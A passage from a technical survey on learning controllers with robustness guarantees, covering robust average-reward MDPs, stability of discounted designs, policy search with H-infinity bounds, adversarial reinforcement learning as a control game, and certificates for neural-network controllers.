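A return bound is closer to a stability guarantee when it covers the long-run average reward per step instead of the discounted sum. If random noise of variance 1 disturbs the loop x(t+1) = px(t), the long-run average of x² is 1/(1-p²) for |p| below 1 and infinite otherwise, so a finite bound on this average over an uncertainty set proves stability for every fixed plant in the set. A finite bound proves less in a finite model, where rewards are always bounded. But if the reward is 1 inside a safe region and 0 outside it, a guaranteed average of 0.99 means that the system spends at least 99% of its time in the safe region in the long run.

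Average rewards are much harder to handle, because they depend entirely on where the system ends up. Wang and Atia (2026), in *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, give a small example. A state with reward 0 leads, with probability ε per step, to a state with reward 1 that the system never leaves. The long-run average is 1 for every positive ε and 0 when ε is exactly zero. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, the discounted return from the first state is less than 1% of the maximum, and it changes smoothly as ε goes to zero. Discounting removes the jump by giving little weight to what happens after the first few dozen steps. The stability boundary is similarly abrupt, since the response of a pole at 0.9999 decays to zero and that of a pole at 1.0001 grows without bound, although the two are almost the same over the first hundred steps.

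In *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, Wang, Velasquez and colleagues (2023) observe that policies designed for discounted rewards usually perform poorly when a system runs for a long time. They prove that (1-γ) times the robust discounted return converges to the robust average reward as γ approaches 1. The proof covers (s,a)-rectangular sets and assumes that, for every policy and every transition table in the set, the system has only one group of states in which it can end up. For γ close enough to 1, policies that are optimal for the robust discounted return are then also optimal for the robust average reward.

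That assumption excludes many systems. A badly controlled queue or inventory can settle into different patterns depending on the policy. Wang and Si (2025), in *Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain*, replace the assumption with a condition on only one of the two players. One such condition is that the adversary can steer the system between its recurring states whatever stationary policy it faces. They also find that the adversary's memory matters for average reward, unlike in the discounted case. If the adversary must fix its transitions while the policy may remember the past, the policy can sometimes guarantee more than the value given by the Bellman equation. Grand-Clément and colleagues show that for some s-rectangular sets no policy attains the best average.

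Wang and Atia allow the long-run average to depend on the starting state. Their certificate gives each state two numbers, the long-run reward per step g and a correction h for the rewards collected along the way. With t steps left, the future is worth about tg + h, so for large t any difference in g outweighs every difference in h. Both players therefore compare g first and use h to break ties. Anyone can check a proposed pair state by state, as with a Lyapunov function, and a valid pair proves the average reward against every adversary, including one with memory. Such a pair does not always exist, and Wang and Atia give conditions under which it does.

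### Recovering stability as the discount approaches one

A discounted design can also be stable, and for the plant above it is as soon as γ exceeds 0.935:

| Discount factor γ | Optimal gain | Closed-loop pole | Optimal cost divided by x₀² | 1/(1-γ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.027 | 1.023 | 29.7 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 0.063 | 0.987 | 66.7 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 0.097 | 0.953 | 103.2 | 100 |
| 0.995 | 0.102 | 0.948 | 107.8 | 200 |

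The last two columns give a simple stability test that de Brusse and colleagues trace to the learning literature. Each step costs at least x². If the optimal cost V is below x²/(1-γ), each step costs more than (1-γ)V, so V is a Lyapunov function. The argument also works for a worst-case cost, so a tight enough return bound can prove robust stability. If a bound Px² satisfies the robust Bellman inequality for every plant in the set and P is below 1/(1-γ), all of those loops are stable, even if the plant varies with time.

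The test is conservative, since only the last row of the table passes it although the loop is stable in three of the four. De Brusse and colleagues compare several conditions on their plant with two states. Requiring V itself to decrease proves stability only for γ ≥ 0.97, and a new condition they propose proves it for every γ ≥ 0.30, while the loop is unstable only for γ between 0.02 and 0.12. They also give methods for finding a stabilising controller with nearly optimal cost when the optimal one fails. For the plant above, any gain slightly over 0.05 gives a stable loop at a cost of about 35x₀², only 18% above the optimum. Stabilising every plant with a ≤ 1.06 requires a gain above 0.06 and raises the worst-case cost to about 46x₀², compared with 40.8x₀² for the robustly optimal but unstable design.

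In continuous time, *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (2025) shows that discounting with a time constant of τ seconds is equivalent to subtracting 1/(2τ) from the plant's growth rates before the design. A loop can then have a finite cost even if its poles have real parts of up to 1/(2τ). The paper also proves that at most one solution of the Bellman equation gives a stable loop. Even without discounting, the equation 2P + q - P² = 0 for the plant dx/dt = x + u has two solutions, and only the positive one stabilises it. A program that learns a solution therefore still has to check whether it is the stabilising one.

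*Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues, 2025) proves a property weaker than stability, called semi-global practical recurrence, for nonlinear plants with random disturbances. A walking robot on random rough ground will eventually fall, so no controller can make it stable for ever, but it can keep returning to certain postures until it falls. The theorem applies to any chosen bounded set of starting states, small probability of failure and tolerance. If the discount factor γ is close enough to 1, the state reaches a target region within a fixed time, except with the chosen probability. The size of the region depends on the noise, the chosen tolerance and how far the controller is from optimal.

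The theorem mainly assumes that a small cost over time implies a small state, and that the difference in optimal cost between any two states stays bounded as γ approaches 1, even though the costs may grow without limit because of the noise. Under some additional continuity conditions, the property still holds with small errors in the model, the measurements and the control input. This result is the closest counterpart to a margin in the discounted theory, but it is much weaker because it proves that some positive amount of error is tolerable without giving a usable figure for it.

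A similar result exists for model predictive control, in which a computer repeatedly optimises the next stretch of inputs. *A New Dissipativity Condition for Asymptotic Stability of Discounted Economic MPC* (2021) gives a condition under which the discounted controller brings the plant to a steady state. In general, that steady state depends on the discount factor.

### What return bounds add

Whether the diverging controller is a bad design depends on what the discount stands for. Grand-Clément mentions the original interpretation, from the 1950s, in which 1-γ is the probability that the process ends at each step. If the task has a 10% chance of ending after every step, 29.7x₀² is the expected total cost, and the controller with a pole at 1.023 is the best one. The state grows by a quarter over ten steps, and fewer than three runs in 100,000 last more than 100 steps. Requiring stability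 would raise the cost by 18% to prevent a divergence that almost never has time to develop. If γ was only a setting that made the learning algorithm converge, as Grand-Clément and colleagues say it often is in game-playing programs, 29.7x₀² is no assurance about a machine that runs all day.

Return bounds also apply to systems for which stability margins have no meaning. A finite decision process does not have to be linear, so it can include a saturating actuator, a switch between modes, a forbidden action, or a patient whose condition changes at random. The bound applies directly to the quantity the user wants to protect, in units such as money or years of life. Grand-Clément and colleagues list medical treatment as one application, since errors in the estimated odds of a patient's progress can change which treatment is best.

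The uncertainty set can be built from data with a chosen confidence level. If the procedure that builds it captures the true transition probabilities in 95% of datasets, the policy's true expected return is at least its bound with a probability of at least 95%, because the bound can fail only when the true probabilities lie outside the set. This guarantee assumes fixed transition probabilities between the model's states, which the sluggish actuator does not have.

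## Learning linear controllers with H-infinity guarantees (2018 to today)

Learning can also target the older guarantees of control theory instead of a bound on return. The simplest case is a linear controller, which is a short list of numbers. The program adjusts these numbers by trial and error, as reinforcement learning does with any policy. This is called policy search or policy optimisation. An engineer with a model of the plant can then compute the margins and the H-infinity norm of the result.

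### Policy search on Doyle's plant

In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Venkataraman and Seiler tried policy search on Doyle's LQG example with q = σ = 1000, sampled every 0.1 seconds. Their policy had two internal states and four adjustable parameters. They took 100 gradient steps from each of 30,000 random parameter settings. They calculated the average cost exactly instead of estimating it from simulated runs, so sampling noise did not affect the results.

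| Controller | Average cost | Stable gains | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact LQG optimum | 137,300 | 0.980 to 1.0007 | 0.07° |
| Best policy found | 148,800 | 0.963 to 1.011 | 0.33° |

The learned policy has a cost 8.3% above the optimum and is slightly less fragile, but an actuator 1.1% stronger than expected still destabilises it. Similar fragility appeared on a simplified flexible aircraft, where the policy had too few internal states to reproduce the LQG controller. Over 25 trials, the learned controllers had similar costs, but some could tolerate a gain increase of up to 31% and others only about 1%.

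Adding more random disturbance during training made the margins smaller, as Doyle had noted for LQG design. The margins grew when the program instead varied the actuator's strength, multiplying the policy's commands in each training run by a random factor within 10, 20, 30 or 40% of 1. Wider ranges gave larger margins but a higher cost.

The small plant dx/dt = x + mu, with an actuator of strength m, shows the difference. If white noise of unit intensity disturbs it and u = -kx, the long-run average of x² + u² is

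(1 + k²)/(2(mk - 1))

Stronger noise multiplies this by a constant, so the best k stays at 2.41. Averaging over m between 0.6 and 1.4 changes the formula. The average is infinite for any k below 1.67, because the weakest actuators then fail to stabilise the plant. The best k rises to about 2.8, and the loop stays stable with actuators down to 36% of nominal strength, compared with 41% before.

Random variation during training can produce a more robust controller, but it gives no guarantee for strengths that training never sampled. Venkataraman and Seiler needed the model of the plant to calculate the margins in the table.

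### Training against an adversary

Training can use the most harmful errors instead of random ones. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) trains two policies on the same simulated machine, one to control it and an adversary to disturb it. Training alternates between improving the controller with the adversary fixed and improving the adversary with the controller fixed.

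For a linear plant with a quadratic cost, this is the H-infinity game from the synthesis section. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, found that the alternating procedure can destabilise the loop even there, with exact gradients. With the signs chosen to make the gains positive, their example is

x(t+1) = 2.7x + 0.45u + 0.15w

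The adversary receives a payoff of x² + u² - 1.44²w² at every step. The controller chooses u = -kx and the adversary chooses w = ℓx. The game has an equilibrium at k = 5.50 and ℓ = 0.88.

Suppose training starts at k = 4.6 with no adversary. The loop is then stable, and the state shrinks to 63% of its previous value at each step. When ℓ rises to 2.47, the state stops shrinking. The adversary now receives a reward of 22.2x² and a penalty of 12.6x² at every step, so its total net reward grows without limit, and its gradient steps push the loop into instability.

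The starting gain, k = 4.6, was bad because it gives a norm of 1.91 from w to the pair (x, u), and the game has a finite value only if this norm is below 1.44. Only gains from 4.95 to 6.66 meet this condition, whereas any gain from 3.78 to 8.22 stabilises the undisturbed plant.

Starting inside the narrower range can also fail. At k = 6.6 the norm is 1.37, and the adversary's best reply is finite, ℓ = -2.56. If the program then freezes the adversary and improves the controller against it, k falls. The frozen adversary's pushes also hold the state back, so less control is needed, and the penalty on those pushes subtracts 13.6x² from the cost at each step. As k falls towards 2.92, the state decays ever more slowly, each step adds about -4x² to the total cost, and the total falls without limit. Without the adversary, the controller at k = 2.92 would let the state grow by 38% per step.

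The double-loop method of Zhang and colleagues avoids both failures. For each controller, it fully computes the adversary's best reply, then takes one small step to improve the controller against that reply. Its convergence theorem assumes exact gradients, small enough steps, and an initial controller that meets the norm condition. Under these assumptions, every later controller also meets the condition, and the sequence converges to the equilibrium.

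An initial controller that meets the condition may be hard to find. Starting from k = 4.6, the program can first reduce the norm itself until k passes 4.95, estimating the slope from the norms of two nearby controllers. This worked in their simulations, but they leave its theory open. Updating both players simultaneously in small steps also worked when the initial controller met the condition. It sometimes failed when the controller didn't, and they have no proof for either case. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) still lists this instability among the known problems of adversarial training.

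### Updates that keep the norm bound

The double-loop method depends on a property that the same researchers had proved a year earlier for a related problem, minimising an average cost while keeping the norm below a limit γ. In ordinary LQR design, the cost goes to infinity as the loop approaches instability, so a program that only takes sufficiently small downhill steps never leaves the stable region. A norm limit has no such barrier. In the example, let the cost be the adversary's best total score from x = 1, with γ = 1.44:

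| Gain k | Norm | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 4.95 (edge of the allowed range) | 1.44 | 48.4 |
| 5.50 (optimum) | 1.08 | 34.0 |
| 6.6 | 1.37 | 54.1 |

A step from 6.6 that overshoots the optimum and lands just inside the lower edge still reduces the cost, so a falling cost doesn't indicate whether the norm limit is close.

Zhang, Hu and Başar (2019), in *Policy Optimization for H2 Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee*, proved that two kinds of update automatically keep the controller within the H∞ limit, a property they call implicit regularisation. The natural policy gradient rescales the gradient to remove the effect of how often the loop visits each state, and the Gauss-Newton step also corrects for curvature. Both need a step size below a bound given in the paper.

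In the example, a gain k meets the norm limit if it stabilises the plant and some positive P, small enough to keep P̃ positive, satisfies

1 + k² + (2.7 - 0.45k)²P̃ < P, where P̃ = P/(1 - 0.0109P)

At k = 6.6, the two sides of the inequality are equal for P = 54.1. The largest permitted Gauss-Newton step moves k to 5.78. With the same P, the left side is now only 35.7, so the P found for the old controller certifies the new one. The proof for matrices works the same way, except that it changes P slightly to make the inequality strict. Two more steps give k = 5.52 and 5.50. The norms at the four values of k, in order, are 1.37, 0.98, 1.07 and 1.08.

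This guarantee covers every controller the program tries, which matters if it learns on a physical machine, but it holds only if the first controller already meets the limit. Zhang and colleagues could not show that the plain gradient, the easiest of the three to estimate from data, has the same property.

### Mu synthesis from simulations

Adversarial training treats the model error as one block. To handle separate errors, *Model-Free μ Synthesis via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Keivan, Havens and colleagues, 2021) develops a version of D-K iteration that needs only a simulator, not the plant's equations. The algorithm injects signals into the simulator where the model error would act and records the results.

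To improve the controller K for a fixed scaling D, the program estimates the current norm and adds a small allowance to set a limit. It then runs the double-loop method to find a controller near the centre of the set of controllers whose norm is below that limit. This controller usually has a lower norm, which the program uses to set the next limit. To improve D, the program changes each scaling slightly, estimates the norm again and moves D in the direction that lowers it.

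The test plant was two masses joined by a spring, with two motors whose strengths could each be off by 25%. After five rounds, the upper bound on mu was within 2% of the value from ordinary D-K iteration with the model. This took about 2,500 controller updates, each with a full simulated trajectory, and 25 minutes on a laptop. Keivan and colleagues have not proved that the method converges, and they do not present it as a rival to model-based design.

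The simulator in this test was linear and noise-free, and the program had access to all four states. Six independent samples of state, input and next state would therefore have been enough to determine the plant's matrices exactly. Given those matrices, a single convex optimization solves this version of the problem. The approach is more interesting for plants whose equations are hard to recover, but the experiment did not include one.

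### Why a norm estimated from data is not a certificate

The program estimates the norm by power iteration. It sends a signal into the loop, records the output, reverses the recording in time and sends it in again. Repeating this finds the input that the loop amplifies most within a window of N steps. The true norm allows inputs of any length, so the estimate is typically too low, as Keivan and colleagues point out. It therefore can't serve as a certificate, which requires an upper bound on the norm.

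Measuring a loop's gain over a finite window can overstate how much model error the loop tolerates. The loop x(t+1) = 0.99x(t) + w(t) has an H-infinity norm of 100 from w to x, so the small-gain theorem guarantees stability for an error w = δx with |δ| below 0.01. Over a window of 100 steps, the largest amplification is only about 44, which suggests that errors up to 0.022 are safe. But an error of 0.02 gives x(t+1) = 1.01x(t), which is unstable.

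Longer windows bring the estimate closer to the true value, and 100 steps was enough for the masses and spring. But two plants can respond identically for 100 steps and differently afterwards, so a finite window gives an upper bound only if the engineer also knows something else, such as the number of states or how fast the response must die away. Keivan and colleagues add an allowance to each estimate so that the next search has a valid start, and they tune it case by case.

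### When the search cannot get stuck

Direct search over controller parameters dates back to at least 2006 and was originally guaranteed to find only a local optimum. More recent theory shows that for some problems every local optimum is global.

In the one-state example, the norm falls to 0.91 as k rises to 6, then rises again. The slope jumps from -0.26 to 0.56 at that point, so no slope near the minimum is close to zero. Theorists therefore look at the range between the slopes on either side, and call the controller Clarke stationary if that range contains zero. Xingang Guo and Bin Hu proved in 2022 that, among controllers that measure every state, every stabilising controller that is Clarke stationary has the smallest possible norm.

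The reason is the change of variables that turned H-infinity synthesis into linear matrix inequalities. The problem is convex in the new variables, so the straight line from the current controller to the best one stays inside the allowed set, and the bound on the norm falls steadily along it. In the original variables, this line becomes a curve of controllers along which the norm starts to fall immediately, so a controller that can be improved in this way is not stationary.

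Guo and Hu showed that a suitable method reaches the optimum, but not how fast the norm approaches its minimum. In August 2026, Wang and Tang's *Zeroth-Order Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization with Convex Liftings* gave a rate for a method that uses only the norms of trial controllers. In each round, the method adds a penalty for moving far from the last controller, which makes the problem convex nearby. It then estimates slopes by comparing the norms of two controllers on opposite sides of the current one, along a random direction.

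To come within ε of the smallest norm, the method needs a number of norm evaluations roughly proportional to

(number of entries in the gain matrix) × 1/ε³

Halving ε therefore takes about eight times as many evaluations. The theorem also guarantees that, with a probability as close to 1 as the user wants, every controller tried during the search stabilises the plant. An earlier analysis of a simpler method relied on this as an assumption.

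The theorem requires an initial stabilising controller, step sizes that depend on problem constants the user may not know, and exact values of the norm. Exact values are the hardest of these to obtain without a model, since a norm estimated from data has errors. Wang and Tang leave noisy values to future work.

### Controllers that see only some of the states

A controller with incomplete measurements usually needs internal states. Changing the coordinates of these states changes the controller's matrices but not its behaviour, so each controller has infinitely many equivalent descriptions, which complicates the search. In 2023 Yujie Tang and Yang Zheng proved that a Clarke-stationary controller is still globally optimal if it has a nondegenerate certificate, which not every controller has. This certificate is a matrix that proves the controller's exact norm and has an invertible block linking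 the plant's states to the controller's states.

A computer never reaches an exactly stationary point, so a practical guarantee must cover nearly stationary controllers. *Algorithmic Optimality Guarantees for Nonsmooth H∞ Output-Feedback Policy Search* (September 2026) bounds how far such controllers are from optimal. Soleymani and Jaillet choose one description for each controller with a nondegenerate certificate and consider only a bounded region of these descriptions. Within that region, a controller's H∞ norm exceeds the lowest one by at most a constant times the smallest slope at that controller. If the region contains a globally optimal controller, this also bounds the gap to the global optimum.

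They also derive a rate for an existing search method, which needs roughly 1/(δε³) evaluations of the norm and its gradient to reduce the slope to ε. The method may combine slopes from controllers within a radius δ of each other. The bound on the excess norm has an extra term for how much the slopes can vary within that radius.

The one-state loop suggests how large this extra term can be near a corner. At k = 5.99 the norm is only 0.003 above its minimum, but within a radius of 0.02 the slope changes by 0.82, so a bound of this form would be far too loose to show how good the controller is. The radius would have to be smaller than the distance to the corner, and that distance is not available to the program in advance. Soleymani and Jaillet also say that their error bound does not prove that any particular method stays among the controllers the bound covers.

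Policy search is unnecessary when the engineer knows the model and the controller may have as many states as the plant. Soleymani and Jaillet state that Riccati equations and linear matrix inequalities already solve the problem in that case. Their paper includes such a method, a bisection that tests one convex condition at a time. Making the result ten times more accurate takes three or four extra tests, while at the rate of Wang and Tang's method it takes about a thousand times more evaluations. Policy search is more useful for controllers with a fixed structure, such as PID, but these guarantees generally do not extend to them.

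Related theory now covers other costs. *Policy Optimization of Mixed H2/H-infinity Control* (2026) treats an average cost combined with a norm limit, and *No Spurious Local Minima in Full-Order Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) treats the LQG cost. A search that cannot get stuck does not guarantee a robust controller, since on Doyle's plant it would lead to the fragile LQG optimum.

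## Certificates for neural-network controllers (2018 to today)

Margins and H-infinity norms are calculated from a frequency response. A neural network has no frequency response, because doubling its input does not in general double its output. Since 2018, researchers have looked for replacements in three ways. Some treat the network, or each neuron in it, as a kind of model error. Others train a Lyapunov function together with the controller and check it by exhaustive computer search. A third group designs networks that cannot destabilise the plant whatever their weights are.

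A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a fixed activation function. Common choices are tanh, which flattens out at -1 and 1, and ReLU, which outputs the larger of its input and zero. On the small plant dx/dt = x + u, the one-neuron controller u = -3 tanh(x) gives

dx/dt = x - 3 tanh(x)

Near zero, this is roughly -2x, so the loop is stable there. But the controller's output never exceeds 3 in magnitude, so the state grows without bound if it starts more than 2.98 from zero, where x = 3 tanh(x). The region of attraction, the set of starting states from which a loop returns to rest, is therefore the interval from -2.98 to 2.98. A plot is enough to find this region for one state and one neuron, but larger systems need a proof.

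### One neuron as an uncertain block

For positive v, the graph of w = tanh(v) lies between the horizontal axis and the line w = v, and for negative v the picture is mirrored. The neuron therefore acts like a gain of unknown size between 0 and 1. The general form of this statement, called a sector constraint, is

(w - αv)(βv - w) ≥ 0

where α and β are the smallest and largest gain. For tanh and ReLU, the values α = 0 and β = 1 hold for every input.

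Now take x² as a Lyapunov function for the one-neuron loop and write w for tanh(x). The rate of change of x² is 2x² - 6xw. The engineer looks for a number λ ≥ 0 such that

2x² - 6xw + 2λ(w - αx)(x - w) < 0

for all x and w that are not both zero. The added term cannot be negative for the real neuron, so if the sum is negative, then 2x² - 6xw is negative too and x² shrinks. The whole expression is quadratic in x and w, which makes the condition a linear matrix inequality (LMI) in λ. With several states, the Lyapunov function becomes xᵀPx and the solver looks for P as well.

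The test fails with α = 0 because the sector then includes a neuron with no output, w = 0, which leaves the unstable plant uncontrolled. If x stays between -r and r, the neuron's gain is at least tanh(r)/r, which can serve as α. For r = 1.91 this gives α = 1/2, and λ = 3 turns the expression into -x² + 3xw - 6w², which is negative unless x = w = 0. A suitable λ exists whenever α is above 1/3, that is, for every r below 2.98. In this example the test therefore finds the whole region of attraction.

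The test becomes conservative when the controller has a second neuron. The controller u = -5 tanh(x) + 2 tanh(x) is the same function as before, but the test gives each neuron its own unknown gain. The worst case is a first neuron with gain α and a second with gain 1. Stability requires 1 - 5α + 2 < 0, so α must exceed 0.6 and r must stay below 1.51. The certified interval is half the true one. Requiring neurons with equal inputs to have equal outputs would close the gap here. In a real network, most pairs of neurons have inputs that are related but not equal, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of neurons.

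### Integral quadratic constraints

Alexandre Megretski and Anders Rantzer published the general theory behind this test in 1997. An integral quadratic constraint describes a block with input v and output w by an inequality that every possible pair of signals satisfies:

∫ [v; w]* Π(jω) [v; w] dω ≥ 0

The integral runs over all frequencies, v and w are the Fourier transforms of the signals, and the matrix Π encodes what the engineer knows about the block. If Π has γ² and -1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the inequality limits the block's gain to γ. Other choices of Π describe sector bounds, delays, saturation or slowly changing parameters.

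Jin and Lavaei (2018), in *Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning*, restate the main theorem. Let G be the known, stable linear part of the loop. The loop has to have a solution when the unknown block is scaled by any factor between 0 and 1, and the scaled block has to satisfy the same constraint. Then the loop is stable if, for some positive ε, the inequality

[G; I]* Π [G; I] ≤ -εI

holds at every frequency. With the Π for a gain limit and one input and output, this says that |G| must stay below 1/γ, which is the small-gain theorem. A block may satisfy several constraints at once. Any sum of them with non-negative weights is also valid, so a solver can search for the best weights. A standard lemma replaces the condition at every frequency with a single LMI. One calculation can therefore handle neurons and missing plant dynamics together.

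Jin and Lavaei describe the network coarsely, as one block with limits on its partial derivatives, the rates at which each output can change with each measurement. The plant has to be stable before the network is added, so a simple linear controller stabilises it first. For the small plant with u = -2x, adding a network π gives dx/dt = -x + π(x). If π(0) = 0, this loop is stable as long as the slope of π stays below 1 in magnitude. The proof covers every network within the limits, including all those that appear during training.

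Their two simulated examples are large by the standards of this field. In the first, four aircraft keep formation while each measures only its distance to its neighbours, which gives a model with 15 states. The plain gain bound certifies derivatives up to 0.8. Using the fact that each aircraft's network receives only a few of the measurements raises the limit to 1.2. Adding the signs the derivatives had during training raises it to 2.5, provided that the networks keep those signs. The learned controllers had a cost of 41.0, compared with 58.3 for the linear controllers alone. In a standard model of the New England power grid with ten generators, the same additions raised the limit from 0.4 to 1.1, and learning reduced the cost from 50.8 to 23.9. Without a limit on the derivatives, performance on the grid began to deteriorate after about 500 training rounds and the controllers eventually disrupted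 the system. The grid certificate assumes that the angles between generators stay within 60 degrees.

### Regions of attraction for whole networks

Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, give every neuron its own sector. They first assume an interval for the inputs of the first layer. Interval arithmetic gives the range of each neuron in the later layers, and each range gives a local sector. One LMI proves that xᵀPx decreases while all the neurons stay within their ranges. A second set of LMIs ensures that the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1 contains only states that keep the neurons within those ranges. The ellipsoid then lies inside the region of attraction.

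The engineer has to choose the width of the initial interval. A narrow interval gives tight sectors but confines the ellipsoid to a small area, while a wide one allows a larger ellipsoid but can make the sectors so loose that the proof fails. Yin and colleagues suggest trying a range of widths and keeping the one that gives the largest ellipsoid.

They applied the method to a pendulum balanced by a network of 64 tanh neurons, which they had trained by reinforcement learning. They treated the sin θ term in the pendulum's equations, where θ is the angle from vertical, as another uncertain block. For angles up to 0.73 radians, θ - sin θ lies between 0 and 0.087θ. They also represented the limit on the motor's torque as a sector. Their second example steers a car model with four states and an uncertain actuator.

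Tanh also has a limited slope. A constraint that uses this limit to link a neuron's values at consecutive time steps can enlarge the ellipsoid, but it adds one state per neuron. For a plant with two states and a network of 64 neurons, the matrix P would grow from 3 unknowns to 2,211.

*Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to controllers that recompute the control input only after the state has changed enough. Its only example is again an inverted pendulum.

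### Training inside the certified set

These methods test a finished network, and the test may fail. In 2024 Junnarkar and colleagues built the test into training. After each reinforcement-learning step, the program tries to certify the new controller. If it can't, it substitutes a nearby controller that it can certify.

Finding the nearest certified controller is not a convex problem, because the controller's weights multiply the unknowns of the Lyapunov function. *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees* (2024) removes most of these products with a change of variables similar to the one used in H-infinity synthesis. The multiplier for the plant's model error still has to stay fixed during this projection.

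The certificate guarantees a chosen disk margin, a margin for simultaneous changes in gain and phase. The test problem was a cart carrying a flexible rod, with one sensor measuring the position of the rod's tip. The required margin was 0.353, which covers gain changes of 3 decibels and phase changes of 20 degrees. The certificate assumes only a limit on the gain of the unknown block, so it also covers errors that are nonlinear or change with time.

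| Controller | Guaranteed disk margin | Average reward (maximum 4,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Two uncertified networks | none | about 3,000 each |
| Certified network | 0.353 | about 2,250 |
| Linear controller, trained the same way | 0.353 | about 1,500 |

The certified network has two internal states and 16 tanh neurons. Each neuron's sector covers gains from 0 to 1, which includes the case where every neuron outputs zero, so the network's linear part must meet the margin by itself. The neurons can improve the reward only in ways that keep the margin across that whole range, which helps explain why the certified network scores below the uncertified ones. The averages come from three training runs per controller.

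Junnarkar and colleagues deliberately used a rigid-rod model for the certificate and the flexible rod for the training simulation, to show that a simple model is enough for the design. However, the proof does not extend to the flexible rod. The masses they give imply that, at high frequencies, the flexible rod's tip responds in the opposite direction to the rigid one, with about an eighth of its amplitude. This is equivalent to multiplying the plant by about -0.13, which is outside the certified disk, where real multipliers run from 0.70 to 1.43. The evidence that the controller works on the flexible rod therefore comes from simulation. The certificate also omits the simulated motor's 20-newton limit.

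### Implicit networks

The controller on the cart belongs to a class called implicit networks. In place of layers, such a network has one vector η of hidden values, defined by an equation in which η appears on both sides:

η = φ(Wη + Uy)  and  u = Ky + Vη

Here y is the measurement, φ applies the activation function to each entry, and W, U, K and V contain the weights. An ordinary layered network is the special case in which the computer can solve the equation one layer at a time. Calafiore and El Ghaoui point out in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (July 2026) that the form resembles the model of an uncertain plant in robust control, with the activation functions in place of Δ.

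The equation that defines an implicit network's output may have no solution or several, a problem that layered networks do not have. A sufficient condition for exactly one solution is that every eigenvalue of |W|, the matrix of absolute values of the entries of the weight matrix W, has magnitude less than 1. Training can enforce a slightly stricter condition after every step. After training, linear matrix inequalities (LMIs) with sector constraints test stability and give an upper bound on a discounted cost.

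Their certified example is the plant x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), controlled by a network with two hidden neurons, with a discount factor of 0.98. The LMI proves that the cost from the starting state x₀ is at most 1.30x₀². The exact cost is 1.07x₀², so the sector constraints make the bound 21% too high. The bound also implies stability by the test from the section on return bounds, since 1.30 is far below 1/(1 - 0.98), or 50.

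They also prove that a neural controller can outperform every linear one for the plant x(t+1) = 1.5x(t) + u(t), where the input may not exceed 1 in magnitude and the starting state is uniformly distributed between -1 and 1. A linear controller that respects the limit from every start can have a gain of at most 1, so it leaves at least half the offset after one step. The neural controller u = -1.5x, clipped to ±1, removes the offset in one step from two thirds of the starting states and in two steps from the rest. Its undiscounted sum of x² over time averages 0.361, while no linear controller that respects the limit can get below 0.417.

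Two ReLU neurons can represent this controller, but an engineer would call it a linear controller with a saturated output. The comparison excludes such controllers from the linear side by requiring that a linear controller's command never exceed the limit. The theorem therefore proves the value of using the actuator's full range, which does not require learning. The proof is a direct calculation that does not use the LMIs. The LMIs are global conditions, and with a limited input no controller can recover this plant from a state beyond 2. Calafiore and El Ghaoui list robustness margins for implicit controllers among the open problems.

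### Learned Lyapunov functions and branch and bound

A sector constraint replaces the activation function with the set of all functions in its sector. A program can instead keep the exact function and check the Lyapunov condition box by box. For u = -3 tanh(x) and the Lyapunov function x², it has to prove that x - 3 tanh(x) is negative for x above 0 and up to, say, 2.9. Because tanh is increasing, the expression is at most b - 3 tanh(a) on any interval from a to b.

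On the piece from 1 to 2 this bound is -0.28, which is negative and so proves that piece. From 2 to 2.9 it is slightly positive, so the program cuts the piece in half and gets bounds of -0.44 and -0.06. This strategy, called branch and bound, also tightens the bounds on mu. For the two-neuron version of the controller, the bound on each piece still treats the neurons separately, but the resulting error shrinks as the pieces get smaller. With enough cuts, the program can prove any interval that ends below 2.98, whereas the sector test stopped at 1.51.

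The piece that touches zero never passes, because the expression is zero at the resting point and no upper bound there can be strictly negative. From 0 to 1 the bound is 1, and each cut verifies the outer half and leaves a smaller piece whose bound is still positive. Verifiers usually leave out a small neighbourhood of the resting point, which then needs a separate argument.

Neural Lyapunov functions are networks trained so that their outputs decrease along the closed loop's trajectories. Training does not prove that they do, and checking this is difficult. Earlier work used general-purpose logic solvers, which could handle only simple controllers, or mixed-integer programming, which requires piecewise-linear equations. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) met this requirement by approximating the plant with another network. A proof about the approximation applies to the original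 equations only with a bound on the difference between them.

*Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) uses α,β-CROWN, a verifier that already worked well on large image classifiers. For each box of states, the verifier calculates linear upper and lower bounds on every neuron and carries them through to the final condition, and it can process many boxes at once on a graphics processor. Yang and colleagues extended it to functions such as sines, so the plant's equations need no approximation.

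Yang and colleagues also weakened the condition on the Lyapunov function V. Earlier methods required V to decrease everywhere in a box around the resting point, and then certified the largest set of the form V < ρ that fits inside the box. The new condition applies only to states in the box where V is below ρ. At each of these states, V must decrease and the next state must stay in the box. These states form the certified region, which may touch the sides of the box. In their example, a plant with two state variables that moves a tenth of the way to zero at each step, the old method certifies a circle and the new one certifies the square around it, which has 27% more area.

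The training program searches by gradient descent for states that violate the condition and trains the controller and V on them. It runs the verifier, α,β-CROWN, only after training. They used this method to certify controllers for a pendulum and for a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. In one version of each problem, the controller did not measure the full state and a second network estimated it. They describe the controllers for these versions as the first neural controllers of that kind with a formal guarantee. The certificates cover a set of starting states for the nominal model and do not account for model error.

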